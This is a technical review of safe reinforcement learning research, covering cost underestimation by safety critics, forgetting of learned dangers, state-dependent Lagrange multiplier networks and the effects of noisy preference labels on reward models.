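Bootstrapping is also slow to remove this kind of error, as the calculation by Lyle and colleagues showed for a lookup table.

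### How far critics underestimate cost

To measure the critic's bias, researchers run the current policy many times, average the discounted cost it incurs, and subtract this average from the critic's estimate. A negative result means the critic underestimates danger.

Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lag, a common reinforcement-learning method with a constraint weight added, using 100 runs per measurement. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy exceeded the limit. SAC-Lag is off-policy, meaning it learns from stored experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. They expected the bias to be worse in off-policy methods because the stored data don't match what the current policy does. To counter the bias, they used several critics to produce a pessimistic estimate.

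Gao and colleagues found the same bias in two methods that learn from fresh experience. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) keeps each policy update small and requires the predicted cost to stay within the limit. PID Lagrangian adjusts the constraint weight according to how large a violation is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is growing. With 1,000 runs per measurement, the critics in both methods consistently underestimated cost in several simulated tasks. Gao and colleagues call the gap significant but show it only as curves and don't report its average size, so their evidence is stronger for the direction of the error than for its size.

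Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that the gap can depend on the stage of training. They trained simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost and the robots exceeded the limit. Later, the error of Li and colleagues' own critic approached zero, while the methods they compared it with were either too cautious or unstable.

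Li and colleagues blame the early errors on sparse costs, because the robot seldom touches a hazard and the critic has few examples of danger to learn from. Changing how the robot explored made little difference in these navigation tasks, and they concluded that underestimated cost was the major bottleneck. Consistent with the sparse-cost explanation, Wu and colleagues found that in a navigation task with sparse costs, even their deliberately pessimistic estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training.

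### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' remedy, called MICE, adds an extra cost near places where something has already gone wrong. The system stores the states in which the most recent policy incurred a cost. It compresses each one into a shorter list of numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the distances between states. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes

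$$c^{I}(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}}\,,\qquad \xi=0.001$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour. If all ten neighbours coincide with the new state, the extra cost is 3.16. If all ten are at distance 0.1 it is 0.95, and at distance 1 it is 0.10. After rescaling these values, the system adds them to the critic's target:

$$y = c+\beta\,c^{I}(s)+\gamma\,\hat Q_c(s',a')$$

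The formula is designed so that one accident raises the estimated cost of everything close to it, including safe states. The factor $\beta$ is meant to limit these false alarms. It rises when the critic's estimate is below the cost observed in sampled runs and falls when the estimate is above it.

The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four in which a simulated robot had to run without breaking a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. On the navigation tasks, MICE violated the cost limit much less than the other methods and earned similar or higher reward. On the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The gap between estimated and true cost also moved close to zero, but this is partly to be expected because $\beta$ adjusts the estimate using the same kind of observed cost that defines the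 gap.

In a better test of the idea, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 in every state. All three gave worse policies than MICE, and raising the constant from 3 to 5 increased violations. So the benefit depends on where the extra cost is added. They also tried taking the higher of two critics' estimates, which reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

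The proof that the method converges to the correct costs applies only to a lookup table and requires the extra cost to fade to zero as training continues. It therefore offers no guarantee for a neural network, where spillover occurs.

### Does spillover cause the gap?

These experiments establish that critics underestimate cost, but they don't separate spillover from selection bias, since both would produce a negative gap. Two simpler causes might also produce one. A new network usually outputs values near zero, while total cost is never negative, so a critic could start too low and take a long time to catch up. And if a critic lags behind a changing policy, its estimates could reflect the costs of an earlier, safer one.

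Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to selection bias, but their argument does not fully fit their own algorithm. The argument starts from a critic that scores each action and a rule that picks the action with the lowest score. The algorithm they implement learns one cost value per state, so it has no scores for individual actions. Selection bias could still arise through which states the policy visits, as in the corridor example, but they did not measure this.

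The success of MICE doesn't show what causes the underestimation either, because an extra cost near known accidents would offset underestimation there whatever its source. The experiment with constants shows that the correction has to be local. This would be expected if safe neighbours were pulling down the estimates for dangerous states. It would also be expected if the critic's errors were larger in rarely visited places, since selecting for low estimated cost produces more underestimation when errors are larger.

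Li and colleagues' explanation resembles spillover. If each dangerous example sits among hundreds of safe ones, most updates in the area lower the estimate toward zero, and because the network shares parameters across inputs, they also lower the estimate for the dangerous example. In a lookup table, sparse costs would slow learning but would not lower an entry that was already correct.

Freezing the policy and continuing to train only the critic could help tell the causes apart. The policy could no longer shift toward low estimates, so there would be no new selection. If updates on safe states then lowered the estimates for dangerous states nearby, spillover would be responsible. The experiment could follow Bengio and colleagues, who measured how each update changed the loss at neighbouring states in Atari games. Wu, Gao, Li and their respective colleagues did not run such an experiment.

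### Catastrophes that the network forgets

Spillover can also erase what a network has already learned about a danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) describes this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the total future reward of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Once the policy avoids a disastrous state, that state rarely appears in training. Updates on other states then gradually raise its estimated reward until the policy returns to it. In a lookup table, the entry for that state would not change until the next visit.

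Lipton and colleagues explain that a larger penalty does not solve this, because the penalty has no effect once the examples containing it have left the stored data. If training samples evenly from the stored data, keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because disasters still become a smaller and smaller fraction of that data.

Adventure Seeker is a very simple game built to show the effect. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and can step left or right by 0.01, with some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs to the right, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the game ends. A sensible policy is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above. The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it collapsed into a policy that always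 moved right, and it began falling off again. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant failure rate.

#### The fear model

Lipton and colleagues' solution was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe is only a few steps away. The number of steps is the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the system adds the states within the fear radius to a danger buffer and the earlier states of that run to a safe buffer. It never discards the danger examples, and it draws half of every training batch from each buffer. The fear model's output, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, lowers the DQN's target:

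$$y = r + \max_{a'}Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $Q$ is the DQN's estimate of future reward and $F$ is the fear model. Since the fear model learns from recorded outcomes and not from its own predictions, errors do not travel back through time inside it. They can still do so in the DQN, whose target includes $F$.

In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 steps and $\lambda=40$, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a short radius gave erratic results. On the bad runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves before failure, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues extended the radius to 20 steps. On the more successful runs, the model often gave intermediate probabilities of 0.1 to 0.5, which may have let the DQN distinguish mild danger from certain disaster.

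They also tried replaying catastrophes more often to an ordinary DQN, but it did not help. They concluded that the agent needs to learn about the danger zone around a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

The Atari results were mixed on safety. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and $\lambda=0.5$. In Asteroids, the fear model raised scores and reduced lost lives. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, but the agent with a fear model learned to play. In Seaquest, the score rose but the rate of lost lives stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have traded lives for points.

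#### How much reward the penalty can cost

Penalizing danger could make a system too timid, so Lipton and colleagues derived a limit on the loss. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the best policy is in the danger zone. If $\eta(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy without the penalty and $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy with it, then

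$$\eta(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;\eta(\pi^*)-\lambda\,\epsilon$$

The policy $\pi^*$ incurs at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in penalties, so its penalized return is at least $\eta(\pi^*)-\lambda\epsilon$. The penalized return of $\tilde\pi$ is at least as high, and removing the penalty cannot lower it.

If the best policy spends 1% of its time in the danger zone, a factor of 0.5 lowers average reward by at most 0.005. With the factor of 40 from Adventure Seeker, the limit is 0.4, a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only when good behaviour almost never comes near danger. It also assumes a perfect fear model. A second theorem covers learned fear models, with an added loss that shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

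#### Forgetting in later systems

Lipton and colleagues' DQNs estimated reward, and later researchers have extended the concern to safety critics. Ju and colleagues keep unsafe examples in a separate store that closely resembles the danger buffer. Their main experiments compare different prediction horizons and do not include a critic trained without the separate store, so the gain from the store itself is unknown.

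The horizon results support what Lipton and colleagues observed about the fear radius. For Ju and colleagues' simulated four-legged robot, looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best. Longer horizons can give earlier warning, but at 50 steps the critic tended to be overcautious on unfamiliar terrain, and the robot performed worse.

MICE retains less than the fear model does, because Gao and colleagues refill its memory with unsafe states from the latest policy to keep it relevant to current behaviour. They suggest that the memory also counters forgetting, but it would lose examples of a danger that the policy has avoided for several rounds. Lipton and colleagues' networks forgot dangers in that same situation.

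Other studies have looked for forgetting in the policy. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) trained agents under changing conditions while the safety constraint stayed the same. Agents trained with CPO forgot more than agents trained with a standard method plus elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Combining consolidation with safety training reduced forgetting. *SafeAdapt* (2026) found that elastic weight consolidation can fail too, and that an agent may lose safe behaviour from one task while it adapts to another. It instead computes a region of parameter values around a safe policy in which the policy provably remains safe on the original task, and keeps all later training inside that region. The method works only when the states and actions are few enough to check every safety-critical state.

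Both studies measured forgetting in agents' behaviour, but a policy can forget a danger that its critic still rates correctly. Researchers could test a critic directly by setting aside a fixed set of early failures and tracking the critic's estimates for them as training continues.

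## Constraint weights that vary by state

A critic's cost estimates change a policy's behaviour only if training gives that cost some weight against reward. In the penalty method described earlier, this is the constraint weight, also called a Lagrange multiplier. Most systems learn one weight for the whole task. When a multiplier network instead sets a weight for each state, an error at one state can spread to similar states.

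### One price for the whole task

With a single weight $\lambda$, the policy maximizes

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. Bista describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violating the constraint. If a shortcut brings 3 more units of reward and 2 more units of cost, the policy gains by taking it at a price of 1 but not at a price of 2.

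Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the system adjusts it after each round of training, by a rule called dual gradient ascent:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big\}$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.01 and a cost limit of 25, a cost of 35 raises the constraint weight by 0.1 and a cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05.

This rule tends to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that it behaves like integral control, in which a controller responds to the running total of past errors. The constraint weight therefore keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, and it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. Because the weight is then too high, the policy keeps reducing its cost below the limit. As the weight slowly falls, the cost rises until it exceeds the limit again.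 Their remedy, the PID update mentioned earlier, also responds to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of constraint weight matters in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On each of four simulated navigation tasks, they trained agents at 25 fixed weights, with ten random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The best weight differed from task to task, and higher weights reduced the return. Adjusting the weight by gradient ascent during training matched the best fixed weight on the two simpler tasks and beat it on the other two, even though the weight oscillated. Agents trained with a changing weight pursued reward first and corrected their violations later, while agents trained with a fixed weight learned more cautiously throughout.

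They also compared gradient ascent with a PID update without the rate-of-change term. The table shows the best return within the cost limit and the share of training steps above the limit after an agent first reached it.

| Task | Gradient ascent: best return | Gradient ascent: steps above limit | PID: best return | PID: steps above limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
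| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | never reached the limit | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The constraint weight was steadier with PID updates than with gradient ascent on every task, but this did not reliably reduce violations. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting. Its coefficient for accumulated violations was 0.0001, while gradient ascent used a step size of 0.035, so some of the steadiness may come from slower adjustment.

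Researchers are still improving methods that use a single constraint weight, $\lambda$, for all states. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address a problem with solving for the weight exactly instead of adjusting it in small steps. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact solution jumps between zero when the cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed weight when it is above. Their method avoids these jumps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a different controller from engineering and report up to 74% fewer safety violations than earlier methods. Both methods still apply the same weight to a clear stretch of floor and the edge of a staircase.

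### A price for each state

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, rule out policies that are safe only on average. They require the expected future cost from each starting state, $v_C(s)$, to stay within the limit wherever some policy could achieve this. Each of these constraints needs its own weight, and a table cannot hold one for every continuous state, so Feasible Actor-Critic trains a multiplier network $\lambda_w(s)$, with parameters $w$, alongside a policy that maximizes

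$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[v(s)-\lambda_w(s)\,\big(v_C(s)-d\big)\Big]$$

where $v(s)$ is the expected future reward from state $s$.

In theory, the trained weight also indicates how dangerous a state is. It is zero where the best policy stays strictly below the limit, and it can be positive where the limit keeps the policy from earning more reward. Where no policy can meet the limit, the violation never ends and the weight grows forever. For example, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so no policy can prevent a crash if an obstacle is 30 m ahead.

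Ma and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks that allowed at most 10% of actions to be dangerous. In 100 test runs per task, their agent exceeded this limit 3 times on one task and 8 times on the other. Three methods that constrain only the average exceeded it between 47 and 77 times. Their agent also had the lowest return on both tasks. On the second task, its return was 7.5, compared with 11.0 to 18.6 for the other methods.

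These results do not isolate the benefit of separate weights. The agent took dangerous actions about 6% of the time on average, well below the limit, so it may have had fewer bad runs partly because it was more cautious everywhere. It also used a different learning algorithm from the other methods. A fairer test would give a single-weight method the same algorithm and a stricter limit, so that both agents had the same average rate of dangerous actions.

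In practice, a weight counts as "infinite" when it exceeds a chosen threshold, which Ma and colleagues set at 2 in the navigation tasks. In one run, the weight exceeded the threshold when a moving block came close. The robot turned and waited, and the weight fell once the block had moved away. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, interpret the weight the same way for highway driving. Spillover could make this interpretation misleading, since a safe state's weight might exceed the threshold only because its neighbours are dangerous.

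If no policy can make a state safe, every update there raises its constraint weight. When a network outputs the weights, these updates may also raise the weights of similar states. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets a large upper limit on the weights to stop them diverging. This bounds the error, but the weights of similar states can still rise as far as the limit.

Some systems work without a network to set the constraint weight. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that in theory its weight should depend on both state and action, but its implementation uses a single number, which grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints. A single large weight can make a policy safe if being cautious everywhere barely reduces its performance. It is a poor fit for a task with long stretches of safe states, where unnecessary caution hurts performance.

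### How a penalty spreads and then fades

Let $e(s)=v_C(s)-d$ be the amount by which expected future cost exceeds the limit at state $s$. Dual gradient ascent changes the network's parameters to

$$w \leftarrow w+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[e(s)\,\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)\big]$$

Training on $s$ changes the weight at another state $s'$ by about $\alpha K(s',s)\,e(s)$, according to the tangent-kernel formula. A cost model stops changing at an input once its output matches the label, but the weight has no label, so training keeps changing it until the policy's behaviour changes.

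Suppose a robot can pass close to the edge of a stairwell (state A) or stay on safe floor a metre away (state B). Expected future cost is 0.6 at A and 0.05 at B, and the limit is 0.1. The kernel is 1 between a state and itself and 0.6 between A and B, the step size is 1, and both weights start at zero.

In each round, the violation of 0.5 at A raises the weight there by 0.5 and the weight at B by 0.3. B is 0.05 below the limit, which lowers the weight there by 0.05 and the weight at A by 0.03. Overall, the weight rises by 0.47 at A and by 0.25 at B, even though B is safe.

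Suppose that after four rounds the weights are high enough to change the robot's behaviour. It makes a long detour whenever it reaches B and never visits A. Expected future cost at B drops to zero, so each new round lowers the weight at B by 0.1 and, through spillover, the weight at A by 0.06.

| Stage | Network: A | Network: B | Lookup table: A | Lookup table: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
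| After four rounds with violations at A | 1.88 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| After ten more rounds on safe floor only | 1.28 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Once the weight at B is back to zero, the robot stops making the detour and passes the stairwell again. If it needs a weight of at least 1.5 at A to keep away from the edge, it will now violate the constraint, and the cycle will start again. A is as dangerous as before, but updates on safe floor have removed a third of its penalty. In a lookup table, the same sequence of updates would have left A's weight at 2 and B's at zero.

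Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent such forgetting. They also use a multiplier network, but they calculate danger from the distance to an obstacle and the speed of approach, so the warning signal can continue during training even when there are no accidents. Their agents converged to zero violations in four simulated navigation tasks. For this approach to work, the designer must know which measurements predict danger.

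### The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network

In their paper on multiplier networks, Zhang and colleagues argue that spillover worsens the usual oscillation because the weight lags behind the policy and the network spreads each late or excessive correction to nearby states. Their method, ALaM, changes both the policy's penalty and how the network learns.

The first change is a quadratic penalty, which grows with the square of the violation. Its effect is to replace the weight at each state with

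$$\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_w(s)+\rho\,e(s)\big\}$$

where $\rho$ is a penalty factor. In the stairwell example, the weight at A had faded to 1.28 when the robot came back. With $\rho=5$ and a violation of 0.5, the effective weight would immediately be 3.78, and it would fall again as soon as the violation ended. This resembles the current-violation term in a PID update, applied separately at each state.

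The correction can take effect before the multiplier network adjusts, but it depends on the safety critic. If the critic misses a danger, $e(s)$ and the extra penalty are both too low. Zhang and colleagues try to counter this by taking the higher of two critics' estimates. A quadratic penalty can also help when there is a single weight for all states. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that an agent trained with this penalty met its cost limit on every task tested.

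The second change gives the network a target to fit. For each sampled state, the target is the weight that an exact update would produce:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_w(s)+\rho\,e(s)\big\}$$

Training then reduces the squared difference between the network's output and this target. In the experiments, the system took five small gradient steps after every 200 policy updates. The penalty factor rose by 1% whenever the average violation was too large, up to a maximum of 5.

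#### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulations. Vehicles and legged or swimming robots had to reach goals, press buttons, circle inside a boundary, or move fast without breaking a speed limit. Each agent trained for 4 million steps, with five random seeds.

The comparison included a single weight, a PID-controlled weight, another augmented Lagrangian method and the multiplier network from Feasible Actor-Critic. All four used soft actor-critic (SAC), the same reward-learning algorithm as ALaM, which makes the comparison fairer than the 2021 one. The other three baselines were SAC-FPI, which updates the policy differently in different regions of the state space, and P3O and CRPO, which learn only from fresh experience.

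ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. The single weight and the older multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID control and the other augmented Lagrangian method reduced the oscillation but often lowered return. On the button-pressing tasks, the single-weight agent violated the constraint severely, while the agents with PID control and the older multiplier network were too cautious.

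Zhang and colleagues present these results as curves and a normalized summary, with no table of final returns and costs. The summary rescales each task so that the worst result is 0 and the best is 1, which can make a small difference look as large as a big one. It is therefore better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the improvement.

They also drew heatmaps of the weights the two networks assigned around obstacles at different speeds. As speed increased, ALaM's weights rose around the obstacles, where a faster robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside them, because a faster robot leaves sooner. The older network did not clearly separate safe from dangerous areas, and at high speed it assigned high weights almost everywhere. In the circling task, ALaM's weights were symmetric for a stationary robot and shifted to the right for one moving right, while the older network's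 weights did not reflect this effect of speed.

The agents rarely reached the highest speeds in training, so the weights there came mostly from what the networks had learned at other speeds. If penalties had spread from dangerous states to safe ones, one would expect a nearly uniform high weight. But the older network's weights might also have been too high for another reason, such as a long run of violations by its unstable policy. The heatmaps show each network's final weights but not the updates that produced them.

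### Does regression reduce spillover?

Zhang and colleagues tested the target itself by training a variant of ALaM that used gradient ascent instead of regression. The variant oscillated more and did worse on both return and cost. They attribute this to gradient ascent corrupting the weights at neighbouring states, whereas regression fits the correct target. The mathematics only partly supports this explanation.

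Suppose the target is above zero, so the maximum in its formula has no effect. The network's error at $s$ is then $\lambda_w(s)-\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=-\rho\,e(s)$. With a learning rate of $\beta$, the first step of gradient descent on the squared error is

$$w \leftarrow w+2\beta\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[e(s)\,\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)\big]$$

This is the gradient-ascent update with $\alpha=2\beta\rho$. It moves the parameters in the same direction, so a given change at the hazardous state causes the same spillover. Any advantage must come from later steps, from targets held at zero or from the quadratic penalty.

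If the target stays fixed, later steps can correct errors that spread from one state to another. In the stairwell example, suppose both weights start at zero and $\rho=1$, with a target of 0.5 at A and 0 at B. A step large enough to take the weight at A straight to its target also raises the weight at B to 0.30. That is above B's target, so the next step lowers it. After five steps of this size, the weight is 0.50 at A and 0.04 at B. Gradient ascent doesn't make this correction, because its push at B depends on the cost there and not on how high the weight has become.

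The benefit depends heavily on the step size. If each step were a hundred times smaller, B's weight would still be 59% of A's after five steps, compared with 60% after the first. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, and their optimizer rescales the steps, so it is unclear how much of the spillover five steps would undo. Their pseudocode also doesn't specify whether the target stays fixed during those steps. If the system recalculates the target from the network's latest output at every step, each one is another gradient-ascent step wherever the target is above zero.

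Preventing targets from falling below zero helps in another way. A safe state might have a weight of 0.1 and an expected cost 0.1 below the limit. With $\rho=5$, the formula without the maximum would give a target of -0.4 and an error of 0.5, while the maximum raises the target to 0 and reduces the error to 0.1. Once the weight reaches zero, the state stops lowering its neighbours' weights. This should slow the forgetting of valid penalties, although B would still have lowered A's weight while its own weight was returning to zero.

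The quadratic penalty may explain much of ALaM's advantage over the older network, but not its advantage over the gradient-ascent variant if both versions used the penalty. The latter advantage could come from fixed targets, from holding those targets at zero, or from a different effective step size, since regression multiplies the violation by $\rho$. The comparison measured return and cost, so it cannot show which of these mattered or how far any update spread.

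Zhang and colleagues prove that their weights converge to an optimal solution, but the proof assumes exact function approximation, meaning the network matches its target at every state. Under that assumption, an update has no unintended effect on other states, so the proof does not limit spillover in a real network. The proof also assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and cost a convex one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual justification for this assumption is hard to extend to separate constraints at every state.

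#### Measuring the spread directly

The emergency-braking problem would suit a direct test because it has only two state variables, distance and speed. Ma and colleagues evaluated it on a grid of 100 by 100 starting states, so a lookup table would need only 10,000 constraint weights. Researchers could freeze the policy and the critic, train the table and a network on the same updates, and measure how much the network changes the constraint weight at states where the table's weight stays the same.

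Researchers could compare gradient ascent with regression toward a fixed target and toward a recalculated one, with and without holding targets at zero. Each method should change the weight at the chosen hazardous state by the same amount. Otherwise, a method could appear to affect neighbouring states less only because it learned less. If regression toward a fixed target changed the weights at neighbouring safe states less, that would support Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

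A second stage could test for forgetting by removing the states near the obstacle from the training data and tracking the constraint weights the network assigns to them. Freezing the policy and critic would keep the danger in those states constant, so any fall in their weights would come from training on other states.

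## Reward models: errors shared by similar responses and found by optimization

Safety critics and multiplier networks learn from numbers, such as observed costs and constraint violations. A reward model learns only from choices between responses, so it has to infer both the scores and which features of a response should affect them. If it learns to reward a feature that doesn't make responses better, it scores every response with that feature too high, and a language model trained on the scores learns to produce more of those responses.

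### What one comparison teaches

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

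$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l),\qquad L=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

A score difference of 0 means a 50% chance, a difference of 1 means 73% and a difference of 2 means 88%.

The loss also determines how a comparison affects other responses. By the tangent-kernel formula, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the score of a third response $z$ by about

$$\eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[K(z,y_w)-K(z,y_l)\big]$$

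The score of $z$ rises if the network treats $z$ as more similar to the winner than to the loser. Features the two responses share cancel out, and any feature that differs between them can get some of the credit for the win.

Suppose a reward model uses only two features: whether an answer is correct (1 or 0) and its length in hundreds of words. The score is a weighted sum of the two, and both weights start at zero. In the only training example, a rater prefers a correct answer of 200 words to a wrong answer of 100 words. The preferred answer is 1 higher on both features, so gradient descent raises both weights equally. Once both weights reach 1, the preferred answer scores 3 and the other scores 1, which matches the rater's choice. But a wrong answer of 300 words now scores 3, higher than a correct answer of 100 words, which scores 2.

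A second comparison, in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one, would fix this. But real responses differ in many ways at once, and no dataset contains enough comparisons to separate every pair of features.

Some datasets also record the strength of each preference, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on these grades, which then predicted new grades to within one level about 85% of the time. The grades show how large the score difference between two responses should be, but not whether length affected the preference.

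### What happens when labels are wrong

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the damage from wrong labels by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the training data. The 160,800 training pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations that raters compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). Wu then tested all the models on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

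The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred response outscored the other. DeBERTa lost half its margin when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma lost half at 32.6%. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%.

Accuracy hides the damage partly because it ignores the size of the score difference. Suppose raters prefer one response to another 90% of the time. The ideal score difference is then $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$. Swapping a random share $s$ of the labels changes the 90% to

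$$s+(1-2s)\times 0.9$$

At $s=18.75\%$ this is 75%, and the ideal difference is 1.10, half of what it was. The better response still scores higher, and with enough data it would do so for any $s$ below 50%. A well-fitted model should therefore lose some margin when its labels become less reliable. The formula is only a rough guide, however, because it never puts the halfway point above 25%, and Gemma's was 32.6%.

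Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the overall accuracy. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of this reordering might also occur between two training runs on the same data.

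As the labels got worse, the scores depended more on length. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% and 20% of labels swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50%, where the labels are pure noise, it fell to 0.15. But the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the responses, reached its highest value of 0.39, so the model still tended to rank longer responses higher. It probably did not learn this from the labels, because random swaps remove the evidence for both length and quality. More likely, the scores were so close together that a slight tendency already in the network could decide their order.

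Wu also used the reward models to choose responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest from up to 64 of them. A reward model trained on the original labels then served as the judge and scored the pick. Choosing with the original labels' model improved the judge's score by 0.335, while choosing with the 50% model brought no improvement. Yet every model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, which is bound to happen because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of any 32 of them. The judge was trained on the same dataset, so the test could not reveal errors already present in the original labels.

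### Random mistakes and patterned mistakes

Which labels were swapped mattered as much as how many. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, both kinds of model lost nearly all their signal, but swapping the 30% with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact. This is surprising, because the loss gradient is largest when a label contradicts a confident prediction.

Human labels are also least reliable on close calls. In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed the switch in only 9% of 200 cases, and many explained why the rejected response was better.

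However, mistakes on close calls don't always destroy the signal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the Bradley-Terry formula to generate noisy labels, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The reward models still improved with more data in much the same way as before. Under this formula, close pairs get the most wrong labels, but each is still more likely to get the right label than the wrong one. Wu's experiment reversed the labels of all the closest pairs, so similar pairs could not correct one another.

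Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied random mistakes mathematically, for methods that train a language model directly on preferences. They assume that examples with opposite preferences form two clusters in the network's internal representation. With well-separated clusters and enough data, the error stays near zero until the noise rate comes close to one half. The gap between the tolerable rate and one half is proportional to

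$$\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. Reducing $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the first factor seven times as large, so tolerating the same noise takes roughly 50 times as much data.

Noise that follows a pattern is harder to average out. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped labels with a probability that varied from response to response, and kept 5% of the labels clean. They measured fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On the HelpSteer dataset, ordinary training scored -0.187. Correcting for a single overall noise rate raised this to 0.100, and estimating a separate rate for each response raised it to 0.343. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the labels reflect how severe a harm is, the same three methods scored 0.652, 0.689 and 0.803.

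The better reward models also produced safer language models. Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, was 0.665 after training with the ordinary reward model and 0.794 after training with the corrected one. Pan and colleagues estimate the noise partly by matching noisy examples to clean ones that are close in a language model's internal representation, so the correction relies on similar responses having similar true labels. The noise came from another reward model's predictions, which may have made its pattern easier to learn than that of human mistakes.

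### When the same meaning gets a different score

Reward models can also generalize too little between similar inputs. If a model gives very different scores to two wordings of the same answer, what it learned about one wording has not carried over to the other.

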